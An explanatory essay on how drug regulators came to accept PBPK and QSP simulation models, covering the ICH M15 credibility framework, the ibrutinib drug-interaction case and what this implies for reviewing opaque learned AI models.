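# How drug regulators came to accept predictive models, and what that implies for opaque AI

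## What a regulator is asked to trust

Before a company may sell a new medicine, a drug regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the European Medicines Agency (EMA) reviews the evidence on how well the drug works, what harm it does and what dose people should take. Most of that evidence comes from trials in people, but for some questions companies now submit a computer simulation instead of a trial report. For example, a company might simulate what happens when patients take its new drug with a common antifungal, and use the result to propose a dose for the label. A reviewer must then accept that dose or reject it and ask for the trial.

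Almost all submissions to regulators now include some simulation, according to *Scientific and regulatory evaluation of mechanistic in silico drug and disease models* (Musuamba, Skottheim Rusten and colleagues, 2021). Often it only adds detail to trial data that would be enough for a decision anyway. The hard cases are those where simulation is the main evidence. Companies can have good reasons to rely on it this way, because a trial may be unethical, for example in sick children, or there may be too few patients to run one.

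How thoroughly a reviewer can check a simulation depends on the kind of model behind it, and explaining why takes a little pharmacology.

### What the body does to a drug

A swallowed tablet dissolves in the gut, and the drug passes through the gut wall into the blood, which goes first to the liver. Enzymes in the gut wall and liver break down part of the dose on this first pass, and the liver breaks down more each time the blood returns. The kidneys and bile remove the rest. Pharmacologists call these steps absorption, distribution, metabolism and elimination.

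If a nurse draws blood every hour or so after a dose and plots the drug's concentration, the line climbs, peaks and falls. The area under that curve, the AUC, measures total exposure to the drug. It follows a simple rule, in which F is the share of the dose that reaches the general circulation and CL (clearance) is the volume of blood that the body clears of the drug per hour:

AUC = F × dose / CL

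Halve the clearance and the exposure doubles.

CYP enzymes, a family found mainly in the liver and gut, carry out much of the breakdown of drugs. One of them, CYP3A4, breaks down a large share of marketed drugs. Drugs can therefore interact. If a second drug blocks the enzyme, the first builds up in the blood. If the second drug makes the body produce more of the enzyme, the first leaves the body faster and may stop working. The usual measure of an interaction is the AUC ratio, which is exposure to the first drug when taken with the second divided by exposure when taken without it.

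For the simplest case, a drug that blocks one enzyme in the liver, pharmacologists can write the ratio down:

AUC ratio = 1 / [ fm / (1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm) ]

Here fm is the fraction of the drug's elimination that goes through the enzyme, I is the inhibitor's concentration at the enzyme, and Ki is the concentration at which the inhibitor halves the enzyme's activity. Suppose fm is 0.9 and the inhibitor is present at nine times its Ki, which leaves a tenth of the enzyme's activity. The exposure ratio is then 1 / (0.09 + 0.1), or about 5.3. If fm is really 0.95, the same inhibitor gives a ratio of 6.9. That small error in fm, which is hard to measure to two decimal places, changes the predicted exposure by nearly a third. For a drug with an fm of 0.3, even completely blocking the enzyme raises exposure only 1.4-fold.

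Real cases are more complicated because the inhibitor's concentration rises and falls through the day and differs between the gut wall and the liver. Some inhibitors also destroy the enzyme, which the body then takes days to replace. The simulation tracks all of these effects at once.

### Curve fits, mechanistic models and learned models

The oldest kind of model in drug development is a curve fit. The webinar summary *Developing Clinically Relevant Dissolution Specifications (CRDSs) for Oral Drug Products* describes one such model, the compartment model, which represents the body as one, two or three virtual volumes with constant rates of flow between them. For an injected drug and one compartment, the concentration at time t is (dose/V) × e^(−kt), and the modeller picks the V and k that best fit the blood samples. V need not match any real volume, and for some drugs it is many times larger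 than the patient. This does no harm as long as the model is used only to interpolate between the doses and times that the trial covered.

Mechanistic models start from the other end, with what is known about the body. A physiologically based pharmacokinetic (PBPK) model has an equation for each organ, roughly of this form:

organ volume × rate of change of concentration = blood flow × (concentration arriving − concentration leaving) − amount broken down

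*Quality Assurance of PBPK Modeling Platforms* (Frechen and Rostami-Hodjegan, 2022) sorts the model inputs into two groups. System parameters describe people's organ sizes, blood flows and enzyme amounts, and how these vary across a population. Drug parameters describe the compound, such as how readily it dissolves or which enzymes act on it. System parameters stay the same from one drug to the next, so every earlier simulation of another drug also tested the model's description of the body.

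Quantitative systems pharmacology (QSP) models also include equations for a disease and for the drug's action on it, so they predict effects as well as concentrations. *A Quantitative Systems Pharmacology Perspective on the Importance of Parameter Identifiability* (Sher, Niederer and colleagues, 2022) dates the start of QSP as a formal research area to a US National Institutes of Health white paper from around 2011.

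In a learned model, such as a neural network, nobody writes down equations for organs or diseases. A training procedure adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the examples. Musuamba and colleagues note that the resulting rules need not correspond to any real mechanism. They call these models and fitted statistical models "black-box", and mechanistic models "white box". They acknowledge that most mechanistic models also contain fitted parts, since a model of a tissue leaves out what happens inside its cells. Frechen and Rostami-Hodjegan see a grey zone between black-box and white-box models.

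People build mechanistic models mainly to predict what nobody has tried. This puts reviewers in an awkward position, because if they had the data to check the exact prediction, they would not need the simulation. Frechen and Rostami-Hodjegan point out that many applications concern conditions that are untested or untestable at the time, so the predictions can be checked directly against data only much later, if at all.

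### Four sources of opacity

Some models are hard to inspect because a company owns the code. Drug developers usually build PBPK models in ready-made software, some of it commercial (Simcyp and GastroPlus) and some open source (PK-Sim). Frechen and Rostami-Hodjegan, who work for Bayer and for Simcyp's maker and so have a stake in the matter, propose that vendors document how they design and test each version and open it to regulators on terms that protect their intellectual property. Closing the code prevents stray outside changes, but it also stops outside researchers from improving the algorithms. The obstacle to inspection is legal and commercial, because the equations exist in readable form and the owner can show them to an inspector.

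Large models are hard to review even when every parameter has a name and a meaning, because no reviewer has the time to check them all. At an October 2025 workshop in Amsterdam, reported in EMA (2026), a panel called reviewing models with thousands of parameters a fundamental problem that needs new ways for regulators and developers to talk. The problem is growing. A speaker from the drug company GSK said the FDA received fewer than five QSP submissions in 2013 and more than 80 in 2023.

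Some models also have parameters that the data cannot determine, which modellers call non-identifiable. Sher and colleagues illustrate this with the model y = abx, where measurements of x and y determine only the product ab. If the product is 6, then a = 2 with b = 3 fits perfectly, and so does a = 1 with b = 6, or a = 0.5 with b = 12. If a drug halves a, all three versions predict y = 3x. If a drug adds 1 to a, they predict 9x, 12x and 18x. So a model can match every existing measurement and predict some new situations well, but be badly wrong in others, and its fit to the data won't reveal the problem. In this example the problem comes from the model's structure, so no amount of data would help. In other models the structure is sound, but the available data are too few or too noisy. Sher and colleagues expect many complex QSP models to have the structural fault.

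Modellers disagree about how much this matters. Some hold that only an identifiable model has predictive power. Sher and colleagues reply that banning the others would rule out many of the uses for which people want QSP, such as predicting the effect of a new drug combination, and that the informal reasoning of biologists and clinicians faces no such ban. This is a better argument for wanting the models than for trusting their predictions. More usefully, Sher and colleagues also recommend that modellers carry the whole range of plausible parameter values through to the prediction, because a single best fit hides how wide the range of answers is. The panel in Amsterdam took a similar position, that identifiability need not be a hard requirement but developers should disclose which parameters the data cannot determine and how that affects the result. Practice lags behind. A research consortium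 that screened EMA procedures involving mechanistic models found that 65% of them dealt with uncertainty only briefly.

Neither access nor time makes a neural network's learned weights transparent. A reviewer who had every weight would still have nothing to check them against, because no laboratory has measured the quantities they represent. Many different sets of weights also fit the same training data about equally well, so the problem with a and b recurs on a far larger scale.

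By this reckoning, a PBPK model is opaque mostly because of secrecy and size. A reviewer who doubts its figure for liver blood flow can look it up, and can object to specific assumptions. QSP models are also readable in this way, which is useful because a liver specialist can judge whether an equation makes sense. But many of their parameters come from fitting, and, as the GSK speaker conceded, the field has few open-source tools and little outside peer review of models. A reviewer can usually follow a QSP model's reasoning and still have no way to tell whether its numbers are right.

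### From an engineering standard to ICH M15

Regulators have settled on a procedure from engineering that fits all of these models. In 2018 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers issued V&V 40, *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation*, a standard for simulations of medical devices. Its central rule is that the credibility a model needs depends on how heavily a decision relies on the model and on the consequences if the decision is wrong. Engineers use the standard to work out how rigorous their tests must be, but it doesn't list which tests to run.

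*Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates* applies the rule in a case study of a metal plate for broken ribs. The engineers rated the consequence of a wrong decision as medium, because a failed plate could injure the patient or require another operation. They rated the simulation's influence as high where it would determine the decision and medium where it played a supplementary role.

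FDA staff proposed using the same steps for PBPK models, and in 2021 Musuamba and colleagues adapted them to drug and disease models in general. They added one element, regulatory impact, because V&V 40 did not explicitly compare a simulation with the evidence that regulators would traditionally expect. They also called for an international guideline. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), in which regulators and industry bodies write common rules for medicines, adopted one on 29 January 2026. The FDA issued it in June as *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), and the EMA's version, *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026), took effect on 23 July. The FDA's version is nonbinding, and "should" in it means that something is recommended but not required.

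Under M15 a developer fills in a table. It opens with the question of interest, the question that the modelling has to answer. Next comes the context of use, which sets out the role and scope of the model, the data behind it and any other evidence that bears on the answer. The developer then gives four ratings of low, medium or high and justifies each:

- Model influence is the weight of the model's output beside the other evidence. If nothing else supports the decision, it is generally high.
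- Consequence of a wrong decision combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is.
- Model risk combines influence and consequence. When the two differ, the weightier one may decide the rating.
- Model impact is the distance between the proposal and what regulators normally expect for such a question. A simulation in place of a customary trial has high impact by definition, as Balmus, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *In Silico Clinical Trials in Drug Development*, observe.

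Model risk determines how much checking the model needs. The checking has three parts. Verification checks that the code and calculations implement the equations correctly. Validation compares the model with data and existing knowledge. Applicability assessment checks whether the model and its data are adequate for this use. Musuamba and colleagues quote the engineers' shorthand for the first two, "solving the equations right" and "solving the right equations". ICH encourages external validation, which tests the model on independent data, and says it can be essential in some cases.

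The ICH guideline is fairly lenient on proprietary software. Developers should make their own scripts, data and model files available to reviewers, and should have documents showing that someone tested the software. ICH does not explicitly ask for the vendor's source code.

### Two invented uses

ICH (2026) has published a completed table as a training example. It covers adding a fixed dose to a label that sets the dose by body weight. The two examples below are invented, and a company could build both models in the same PBPK software. Drug A treats hay fever and has an fm of about 0.3 for CYP3A4. Drug B treats irregular heart rhythm, has an fm of about 0.9 for CYP3A4, and becomes dangerous at exposures not far above effective ones.

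| Item | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Do patients on a weak CYP3A4 inhibitor need a lower dose? | What dose should patients take with a strong CYP3A4 inhibitor? |
| Context of use | A PBPK model predicts the AUC ratio. A trial with a strong inhibitor, which found a ratio of 1.4, is the main evidence. | A PBPK model predicts the AUC ratio. Nobody has tested Drug B with any inhibitor. |
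| Model influence | Low: a weak inhibitor should do less than the strong one in the trial. | High: no other evidence on the interaction exists. |
| Consequence of wrong decision | Low: volunteers tolerated five times the usual exposure. | High: too much can cause a fatal arrhythmia, too little leaves one untreated. |
| Model risk | Low | High |
| Model impact | Low: agencies already recommend simulation for such questions. | High: the normal standard is a trial in volunteers. |
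| Technical criteria | The model must reproduce the trial's ratio to within 25%. | Predictions for 12 drug pairs that played no part in building the model must fall within 25% of the measured ratios. Data from people must confirm fm. |
| Appropriateness | Another trial would add little. | The company argues that a trial would endanger volunteers. |
| Evaluation | The model gives 1.3 for the strong inhibitor and 1.1 for the weak one. | 11 of 12 pairs pass. The predicted ratio is 5.3, or 6.9 if fm is 0.95, which the data do not exclude. |
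| Outcome | The model's result counts as evidence. No dose change. | The model's result does not count as evidence for a dose. The label warns against the combination. |

The company had hoped to recommend a fifth of the normal dose for Drug B. If the true ratio is 6.9, patients on that dose would get nearly 40% more exposure than intended, which may be too much for this drug. The same error in fm would hardly matter for a drug with a wide margin of safety. ICH notes more generally in a footnote that model risk is tied to a specific question and is not inherent in the model.

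The company fills in every row, including the outcome. The ratings are a matter of judgment, and a regulator may well dispute them. Balmus and colleagues applied M15 to a published simulation of inclisiran, a cholesterol-lowering drug, which predicted 25.2% fewer major cardiovascular events over five years. Because the simulation was the only evidence for that figure, ICH's general rule points to high influence. Balmus and colleagues chose medium because regulators had already approved the drug and no approval depended on the result. Both ratings are defensible, and they lead to different amounts of checking. In the same exercise, four of the five studies had no defined context of use.

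M15 also leaves the technical questions open. EMA's *Setting the scene* (2025), a slide deck for the Amsterdam workshop, lists what the guideline would not address, including identifiability, how to measure uncertainty and how to construct virtual patient populations. EMA plans a separate guideline for mechanistic models. Until it exists, a reviewer who rates a QSP model as high-risk knows that it needs a great deal of checking but has little official guidance on what would be enough.

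### Learned models under the same rules

ICH lists artificial intelligence and machine learning alongside PBPK and QSP among the methods that M15 covers, and the same table applies to all of them. In the guideline, ICH acknowledges that each method has its own typical weakness, such as gaps in knowledge for a mechanistic model and overfitting for a learned one. An overfitted model has learned chance patterns in its training data that will not recur.

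The line in the ICH guideline that matters most for opaque models is that a model's structure and parameters should be consistent with "available knowledge on drug characteristics, pharmacology, physiology, and disease pathophysiology, when relevant". ICH doesn't define when that knowledge is relevant. The phrase "when relevant" may simply exempt curve fits, whose virtual volumes were never claimed to match anything in the body. On that reading, neural networks are exempt too, and a company can submit one without explaining any mechanism behind its predictions, provided it performs well enough on independent data for the model risk. A stricter reviewer could argue that pharmacology is always relevant to a prediction about a drug, and ask why the network's output should hold for patients unlike those in its training data. The text supports either reading. Since 2025, the FDA has also had a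 separate, more detailed draft framework for AI models.

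## Ibrutinib: simulated drug interactions on a label

Regulators had been accepting simulated drug interactions for well over a decade when ICH adopted M15. One of the best-documented cases is ibrutinib (Imbruvica), a capsule that the FDA approved in November 2013 for mantle cell lymphoma, a cancer of white blood cells. Enzymes of the CYP3A group (CYP3A4 and CYP3A5) break down more than nine-tenths of each dose before it reaches the general circulation, so a second drug that blocks them can greatly raise a patient's exposure to ibrutinib. Cancer patients often need such drugs, which include common antifungals and antibiotics. By the time of approval, ibrutinib's developers had tested only one of these inhibitors in people, and the label's dose advice for several others came from a PBPK model.

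### How the model works

A PBPK model splits the body into a dozen or so compartments, such as fat, muscle, brain, kidney, gut and liver. As Shebley, Sandhu and colleagues (2018), in *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Model Qualification and Reporting Procedures for Regulatory Submissions*, describe it, each compartment has a volume and a blood flow, and arterial and venous blood connect them all. In the simplest version, the drug passes between blood and tissue so fast that only blood flow limits how quickly an organ fills. For an organ that does not break the drug down, the organ equation given earlier then becomes, in symbols:

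V × dC/dt = Q × (A − C/Kp)

V is the organ's volume, Q its blood flow, C the drug's concentration in the organ and A the concentration in the arriving blood. Kp measures how strongly the tissue takes up the drug. If Kp is 10, the concentration in the tissue is ten times that in the blood leaving it. The organ fills with drug on a time scale of V × Kp / Q. With round numbers, that is about two minutes for a 1.5-litre organ with a flow of 0.75 litres a minute and a Kp of 1, and more than eight hours for 15 litres of body fat with a flow of 0.3 litres a minute and a Kp of 10.

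The liver needs one more term, because its enzymes remove drug:

V × dC/dt = Q × (B − C/Kp) − X × C/Kp

B is the average concentration in the blood that enters the liver, including drug that the gut has just absorbed. X is the enzymes' capacity, the volume of blood they could clear each minute if the blood supply were unlimited. The software solves all the equations together in small time steps. It models the gut in more detail, as a series of segments, each with its own acidity, surface area and transit time. It then repeats the calculation for many virtual people, who differ as real people do.

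V and Q are system parameters and Kp is mostly a drug parameter, but some quantities mix the two. *Recent Advances in Development and Application of Physiologically-Based Pharmacokinetic (PBPK) Models* (Jamei, 2016) gives the example of the share of a drug that is unbound in the blood, which depends on how tightly the drug binds to the protein albumin and how much albumin the person has. A modeller who enters binding strength and albumin level separately can simulate a patient with low albumin without new experiments on the drug.

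X is calculated from laboratory measurements of how fast a drug disappears when mixed with liver cells, or with enzyme-bearing fragments of them called microsomes. The FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology and Biopharmaceutics Review(s)* of ibrutinib (2013) lists the company's figure, 8,676 microlitres a minute for each milligram of microsomal protein. A gram of liver contains roughly 40 milligrams of that protein and a liver weighs about 1.6 kilograms, so a whole liver could clear about 555 litres a minute. But enzymes can act only on the free drug, which is about 3% of the ibrutinib in the blood, so X is about 18 litres of blood a minute.

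The liver receives only about 1.5 litres of blood a minute. When inflow and removal balance, the equation above gives the share of the drug that escapes the liver on one pass as Q / (Q + X), or about 8% for ibrutinib. *Progress in Prediction and Interpretation of Clinically Relevant Metabolic Drug-Drug Interactions* (Fowler, Morcos and colleagues, 2017) cites a measured value of 16% in volunteers who had eaten, which is fair agreement for a hand calculation from test-tube data.

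The agreement depends on treating the liver as one well-stirred tank. Snoeys (2019), in *Application of PBPK modeling to support labelling initiatives*, compares that equation with one that treats the liver as a bundle of parallel tubes. With the same inputs, the parallel-tube equation gives e^(−X/Q) as the share of the drug that escapes removal by the liver, which is less than one molecule in 100,000. The two equations nearly agree for a drug that the liver removes slowly, but for ibrutinib a modeller has to know which one to use. Snoeys therefore lists the model's structure as something to verify separately, alongside the drug inputs and the physiology. Snoeys works for Janssen, which developed ibrutinib with Pharmacyclics.

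### The interaction formula and its ceiling

An inhibitor that competes with a drug for the same enzyme slows the enzyme in a way biochemists understand well. Shebley and colleagues give the standard equation:

rate = Vm × S / (S + Km × (1 + I/Ki))

S is the drug's concentration, I is the inhibitor's, Vm is the enzyme's top speed, and Km is the drug concentration at which the enzyme runs at half that speed. At ordinary doses S is usually far below Km, so the lone S in the denominator hardly matters and the rate is approximately (Vm/Km) × S / (1 + I/Ki). The inhibitor therefore divides the enzyme's capacity by 1 + I/Ki.

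The next step is to connect capacity to exposure. For a swallowed drug that only the liver removes, the share that survives the first pass is Q / (Q + X), and the clearance is Q × X / (Q + X). Because AUC = F × dose / CL, the blood flow cancels and AUC = dose / X. Exposure is inversely proportional to the enzymes' capacity. If one enzyme supplies a fraction fm of that capacity, an inhibitor of that enzyme reduces X to X × [fm / (1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm)]. This yields the AUC ratio stated earlier:

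AUC ratio = 1 / [ fm / (1 + I/Ki) + (1 − fm) ]

For a drug with an fm of 0.95, a strong inhibitor at 20 times its Ki gives a ratio of 1 / (0.045 + 0.05), or about 10.5. A moderate inhibitor at 3 times its Ki gives 1 / (0.2375 + 0.05), or about 3.5. As the inhibitor gets stronger, the first term in the denominator approaches zero and the ratio approaches 1 / (1 − fm), which is 20 here and depends only on the share of the drug that other routes remove.

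A single trial with a very strong inhibitor therefore measures fm. This can matter a great deal, because laboratory estimates of fm are sometimes badly wrong. Laboratory work on deuruxolitinib, a drug for hair loss, suggested that CYP3A4 handled about 87% of it, which would allow an almost eightfold rise in exposure. When volunteers took it with itraconazole, a strong inhibitor, exposure rose only 1.27-fold. *The Evolution and Future Directions of PBPK Modeling in FDA Regulatory Review* (Li, Sun and Zhang, 2025) reports that the company then cut the CYP3A4 share in its model to 21%. The formula gives the same share, since 1 / (1 − 0.21) is about 1.27.

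Once a trial has established fm, weaker inhibitors are much easier to predict. Suppose the true fm in the example were 0.90. The strong inhibitor would then give 7.0 instead of 10.5, a difference that a trial would easily detect, but the moderate one would still give 3.1 instead of 3.5. Even with an fm of 1, the moderate inhibitor's effect could not exceed 4. The remaining uncertainty is mainly about the moderate inhibitor's strength in the body, which pharmacologists can find from earlier trials with probe drugs such as midazolam, a sedative cleared almost entirely by CYP3A. Fowler and colleagues call this use of a model interpolation, because the unknown case lies between no inhibitor and one that has been tested.

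A simulation can support a reliable conclusion even when fm is disputed. Repaglinide, a diabetes drug, has an fm for the enzyme CYP2C8 of either 0.59 or 0.83, depending on the evidence used, so blocking the enzyme could raise exposure at most 2.4-fold or 5.9-fold. To show that its cancer drug alectinib, a CYP2C8 inhibitor, would not disturb repaglinide, Roche ran the simulation with both values and with alectinib up to 30 times more potent than the laboratory had measured. Exposure rose by more than 25% only when the higher fm was combined with a potency considerably above the measured one. The FDA accepted the simulations in place of a trial.

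The simple formula leaves out the gut wall, which also contains CYP3A. Fowler and colleagues cite a study in which ketoconazole, a strong inhibitor, raised exposure to alprazolam 2.6-fold and to midazolam 17-fold. CYP3A breaks down both sedatives, but far more midazolam is lost on its first pass through the gut and liver. Laboratory work put CYP3A's share of ibrutinib's metabolism at 95.8%, so blocking the enzyme in the liver alone could raise exposure at most about 24-fold. Only about half the drug survives the gut wall, so a complete block there could double exposure again. Much of the full model's advantage over the formula comes from simulating both organs at once.

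### What the company tested and what it simulated

Janssen used the model before it had any interaction data. Simulations predicted that ketoconazole would raise ibrutinib exposure 20- to 30-fold. Snoeys reports that the team therefore cut the ibrutinib dose for the combined treatment from 140 milligrams to 40. Eighteen healthy volunteers took 120 milligrams of ibrutinib alone and then, some days later, 40 milligrams during a six-day course of ketoconazole. After adjustment for dose, ketoconazole raised the AUC 24-fold and the peak concentration 29-fold.

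A second trial used rifampin, an antibiotic that makes the body produce more CYP3A. Rifampin cut ibrutinib exposure to about 8% of normal. Only preliminary results existed when the FDA approved ibrutinib, and its approval letter required the final report, which the company submitted that December.

According to the FDA's review, the company first built the model from laboratory data and from studies of ibrutinib without interacting drugs, but adjusted one uncertain input, the free fraction of drug in the gut wall, by fitting. It then compared the model with the two interaction trials. For ketoconazole, the mean simulated AUC ratio was 27 and the mean measured ratio was 30. (The 24 above is a geometric mean, which gives less weight to extreme values.) For rifampin, both were 0.08. Peak concentrations matched less well. Fowler and colleagues report that ketoconazole raised the peak 19-fold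 in the simulation and 29-fold in the trial. The reviewers judged the model adequate for predicting the effects of weaker inhibitors and inducers.

In the third step, the company simulated four drugs that nobody had tested with ibrutinib. In the simulations, the moderate inhibitors erythromycin and diltiazem raised ibrutinib exposure 8.6-fold and 5.5-fold. Fluvoxamine, a weak inhibitor, doubled it, and efavirenz, a moderate inducer, reduced it to 0.4 times the normal level.

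The FDA had asked for model files that its staff could run. A reviewer used them to simulate two more drugs, fluconazole and the HIV drug ritonavir, and to look for workable doses. One idea was to take ibrutinib two hours before the inhibitor. With ketoconazole, this reduced the simulated rise from 29-fold to about 5-fold. With ritonavir, the rise stayed near 40-fold, because ritonavir inactivates the enzyme and the effect of earlier doses persists.

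The reviewer also simulated a dose of 140 milligrams, a quarter of the normal 560. The FDA wanted exposure to stay above the level from 140 milligrams taken alone, which might still work, and below about twice the level from 560 milligrams. In one average virtual volunteer, in whom erythromycin raised exposure 7.0-fold, the quarter dose with erythromycin gave 1.9 times the normal exposure, just under the upper limit. Under the company's own estimate of an 8.6-fold increase, it would give 2.15 times the normal exposure, slightly over the limit. The company could not offer a lower dose because 140 milligrams was the only capsule strength.

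In the original label, *Highlights of Prescribing Information* (2013), Pharmacyclics told doctors to avoid strong and moderate inhibitors, and to reduce the dose to 140 milligrams if a patient had to take a moderate one. It cited PBPK simulations suggesting that diltiazem and erythromycin may raise exposure "6 to 9-fold in fasted condition" and that efavirenz may lower it by up to threefold.

The same model failed for patients with liver disease, and the FDA refused to base any dose for them on it. It predicted that moderate disease would raise exposure to the drug 14-fold, but the first three such patients in a trial showed a rise of about sixfold. The company had expected trouble because the software had also overestimated exposure to Janssen's other drugs in virtual patients with liver disease. Both uses of the model had the same parameters for ibrutinib but different descriptions of the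 body. Many trials had tested the description of healthy volunteers, but few had tested the one for people with cirrhosis. Snoeys shows that a later version of the software calculated an 8.7-fold rise for moderate disease, compared with a final measurement of 8.0-fold. That calculation is weaker evidence than a forecast because it came after the trial.

### Was it the first, and were there 24 claims?

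*Innovative Approaches to Optimize Clinical Transporter Drug–Drug Interaction Studies* (Paglialunga, Benrimoh and van Haarst, 2024) describes ibrutinib as the first drug for which the FDA accepted PBPK modelling, and says that 24 claims on its label rest on modelling instead of clinical studies. Both statements are doubtful.

Simulations had informed drug labels before ibrutinib. Jamei's list of such drugs starts with Revatio, a form of sildenafil that the FDA reviewed in 2009, and Fowler and colleagues also date the practice to 2009. Snoeys's list of Janssen products includes rilpivirine, an HIV drug approved in May 2011, for which the company used a model to find the right dose alongside an antibiotic. Macitentan, a drug for high blood pressure in the lungs, was approved less than four weeks before ibrutinib, and it too had a simulated effect of a strong CYP3A inhibitor.

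The figure of 24 matches a count by Certara, which sells Simcyp, the software the company used. The FDA's review reports simulations of six untested combinations, and Fowler and colleagues list five more. But the label names exactly 24 untested inhibitor drugs, excluding grapefruit, which may be where the number comes from. The label includes most of them because they belong to the same strength class as a drug that someone had tested or simulated. The ketoconazole trial alone would have justified the advice on strong inhibitors.

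### What later trials measured

The label's estimate applied to people who had fasted. Patients in the cancer trials had taken ibrutinib closer to meals, and their exposure was about twice that of fasting volunteers. Janssen's explanation was that a meal increases blood flow through the gut and liver just as the drug first passes through them, so less of it is broken down. (Blood flow cancels in the simple formula only because the formula assumes the same flow during the first pass and afterwards.) An inhibitor then has less breakdown to prevent, so interactions should be smaller after food. Janssen simulated interactions after food too, but the results did not go on the label.

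Trials after approval found smaller effects, as Janssen had expected. Snoeys reports a tenfold rise with itraconazole. The 2026 review *Risk stratification of ibrutinib toxicity co-administered with triazole antifungals* gives a 5.7-fold rise with voriconazole in patients who had eaten. Later product information, MIMS's *Imbruvica Drug Interactions*, gives the measured figure for erythromycin in patients with blood cancers.

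| Second drug | Effect on CYP3A | Simulated AUC ratio, fasting | Simulated AUC ratio, with food | Measured AUC ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ketoconazole | Strong inhibitor | 27 | – | 24 |
| Itraconazole | Strong inhibitor | – | 10.7 | about 10 |
| Voriconazole | Strong inhibitor | – | 6.4 | 5.7 |
| Erythromycin | Moderate inhibitor | 8.6 | 5.1 | 3.0 |
| Diltiazem | Moderate inhibitor | 5.5 | – | – |
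| Fluvoxamine | Weak inhibitor | 2.0 | – | – |
| Rifampin | Strong inducer | 0.08 | – | 0.08 |
| Efavirenz | Moderate inducer | 0.4 | – | – |

The simulations for the two antifungals were close to the measured effects. They were probably genuine forecasts, because Fowler and colleagues mention simulations of both drugs in early 2017, before the trial results appeared in print. The simulations clearly overestimated the effect of erythromycin, which was measured at about a third of the fasting estimate and three-fifths of the estimate with food. Erythromycin is also the only moderate inhibitor in the table with a measured AUC ratio, so the simulations were tested least for the class where the label relied on them.

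The simulation overestimated the interaction, which was the safer error for toxicity. With a threefold interaction, 140 milligrams gives about three-quarters of the exposure from 560 milligrams, which is still inside the FDA's window. Snoeys concludes that the trials verified the 2013 dosing advice. That is fair for the advice itself, but because of the overestimate, some patients probably took less ibrutinib than they could have. The US label no longer gives the simulated 6- to 9-fold range. It originally told doctors to avoid combining ibrutinib with CYP3A inhibitors, but by April 2020 it told them to modify the dose instead. The dose with a moderate inhibitor is now 280 milligrams, according to *Managing novel therapies and concomitant medications in chronic lymphocytic leukemia* (2025). With a threefold interaction, that matches the exposure from 840 milligrams, the highest daily dose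 in the main trials.

### From a few submissions to a routine tool

Jamei cites an FDA count of 136 submissions with PBPK modelling between 2008 and October 2014. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling in Regulatory Decision-Making at the European Medicines Agency*, by Luzon, Blake and colleagues, reports 67 procedures with such models, covering 55 products, by the end of 2015. Companies submitted some of these models in response to regulators' questions. The European agency was cautious in public. The EU label for macitentan gives a simulated threefold interaction and adds that "the uncertainties of such modeling should be considered."

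Some of these uses extrapolated beyond the clinical data. Eliglustat, a drug for the inherited disorder Gaucher disease, is broken down mainly by the enzyme CYP2D6 and otherwise by CYP3A4. Some people inherit no working CYP2D6. Ketoconazole, a strong CYP3A inhibitor, raised eliglustat exposure fourfold in other people, but nobody had tested the combination in those without working CYP2D6. The simulation predicted a 6.2-fold increase for this group because they depend more on CYP3A4, and the FDA's 2014 label rules out strong CYP3A inhibitors for them.

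The FDA and EMA issued formal guidelines later, in 2018. The FDA's, from September, covers the format and content of a PBPK report, so that reviewers can find the model's purpose, inputs and tests. The EMA's, from December, also covers reporting but puts more weight on qualification, meaning evidence that the software platform is reliable for the type of question at hand. While both guidelines were still drafts, Shebley and colleagues, most of them modellers at companies that use Simcyp, argued that an equation based on accepted principles counts as qualified for any enzyme it describes, so success with CYP3A4 also supports predictions for CYP2C8. This argument is sound for the competition equation, but not for the numbers that go into it, which have to be measured for each enzyme.

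Zhu (2025), in *Shaping the Path Forward*, a presentation by the director of the FDA's pharmacometrics division, gives yearly counts of PBPK submissions. These add up applications to market drugs and applications to test them in people:

| Year | PBPK submissions to the FDA |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 30 |
| 2018 | 59 |
| 2019 | 60 |
| 2020 | 64 |
| 2021 | 106 |
| 2022 | 90 |
| 2023 | 84 |
| 2024 | 102 |

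Li and colleagues counted only newly approved drugs. Of the 245 that the FDA approved from 2020 to 2024, 65 (26.5%) had a PBPK model in the file. The share fell to 12% in 2024, although Zhu's total rose that year. The two counts cover different things, since most drugs in early testing never reach approval and those that do take years. The fall therefore need not mean that companies are losing interest. Li and colleagues call the models "pivotal evidence", but they found them by searching review documents for the term PBPK and checking the context by hand, so some of the 65 probably played a smaller part.

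### Why interactions came first

Drug interactions suited simulation partly because the biology was simple and well measured. One enzyme often dominates, laboratories can study it in isolation, and the equation for how drugs compete for it is decades old. It also helped that the ibrutinib model only had to predict the drug's concentration in the blood, which is much easier than predicting whether a tumour will shrink.

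More important, in my reckoning of the evidence above, was that people could check the predictions cheaply.

An interaction trial needs perhaps twenty healthy volunteers and a few weeks, and its result can be compared directly with the simulated one. Companies had run many such trials for other reasons, so a record of the simulations' accuracy built up. Jamei cites an evaluation of 26 inhibition cases that nine companies submitted to the FDA between 2009 and 2013. The simulated AUC ratio was within 1.25-fold of the measured one in 81% of the cases and within twofold in all of them. Jamei works for Simcyp's maker, and companies may have submitted only their better models, so these figures probably overstate the method's accuracy somewhat.

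Janssen's internal record from 2007 to 2012 shows that its mechanistic models predicted drug interactions quite well from laboratory data alone, and better once its modellers had checked them against one interaction trial. With only laboratory data, 70% of predictions came within 1.3-fold of the measured result and 96% within twofold. After a check against one trial, 93% came within 1.3-fold and all came within twofold.

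Regulators also had easy alternatives to relying on a doubtful prediction. They could tell doctors to avoid the combination, as the FDA did for ibrutinib with strong inhibitors, or ask for a trial after approval. Without the simulation, the label might have had nothing specific on moderate inhibitors, leaving doctors to guess.

Fowler and colleagues trust PBPK predictions less for enzymes such as aldehyde oxidase, because few drugs depend on that enzyme alone, so few trials can test the model. They also see difficulty with inhibitors like ritonavir, which simultaneously blocks CYP3A4, inactivates it and makes the body produce more of it. The EMA could not rule out from the laboratory and PBPK data that ibrutinib itself inhibits CYP3A4 in the gut, because ibrutinib broke down during the laboratory tests. In the files that Li and colleagues examined, 95 of 116 uses of PBPK models were for drug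 interactions, about 7% were for dosing in patients with liver or kidney disease, and under 3% were for dosing in children.

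## Simcyp: the first simulation platform qualified in Europe

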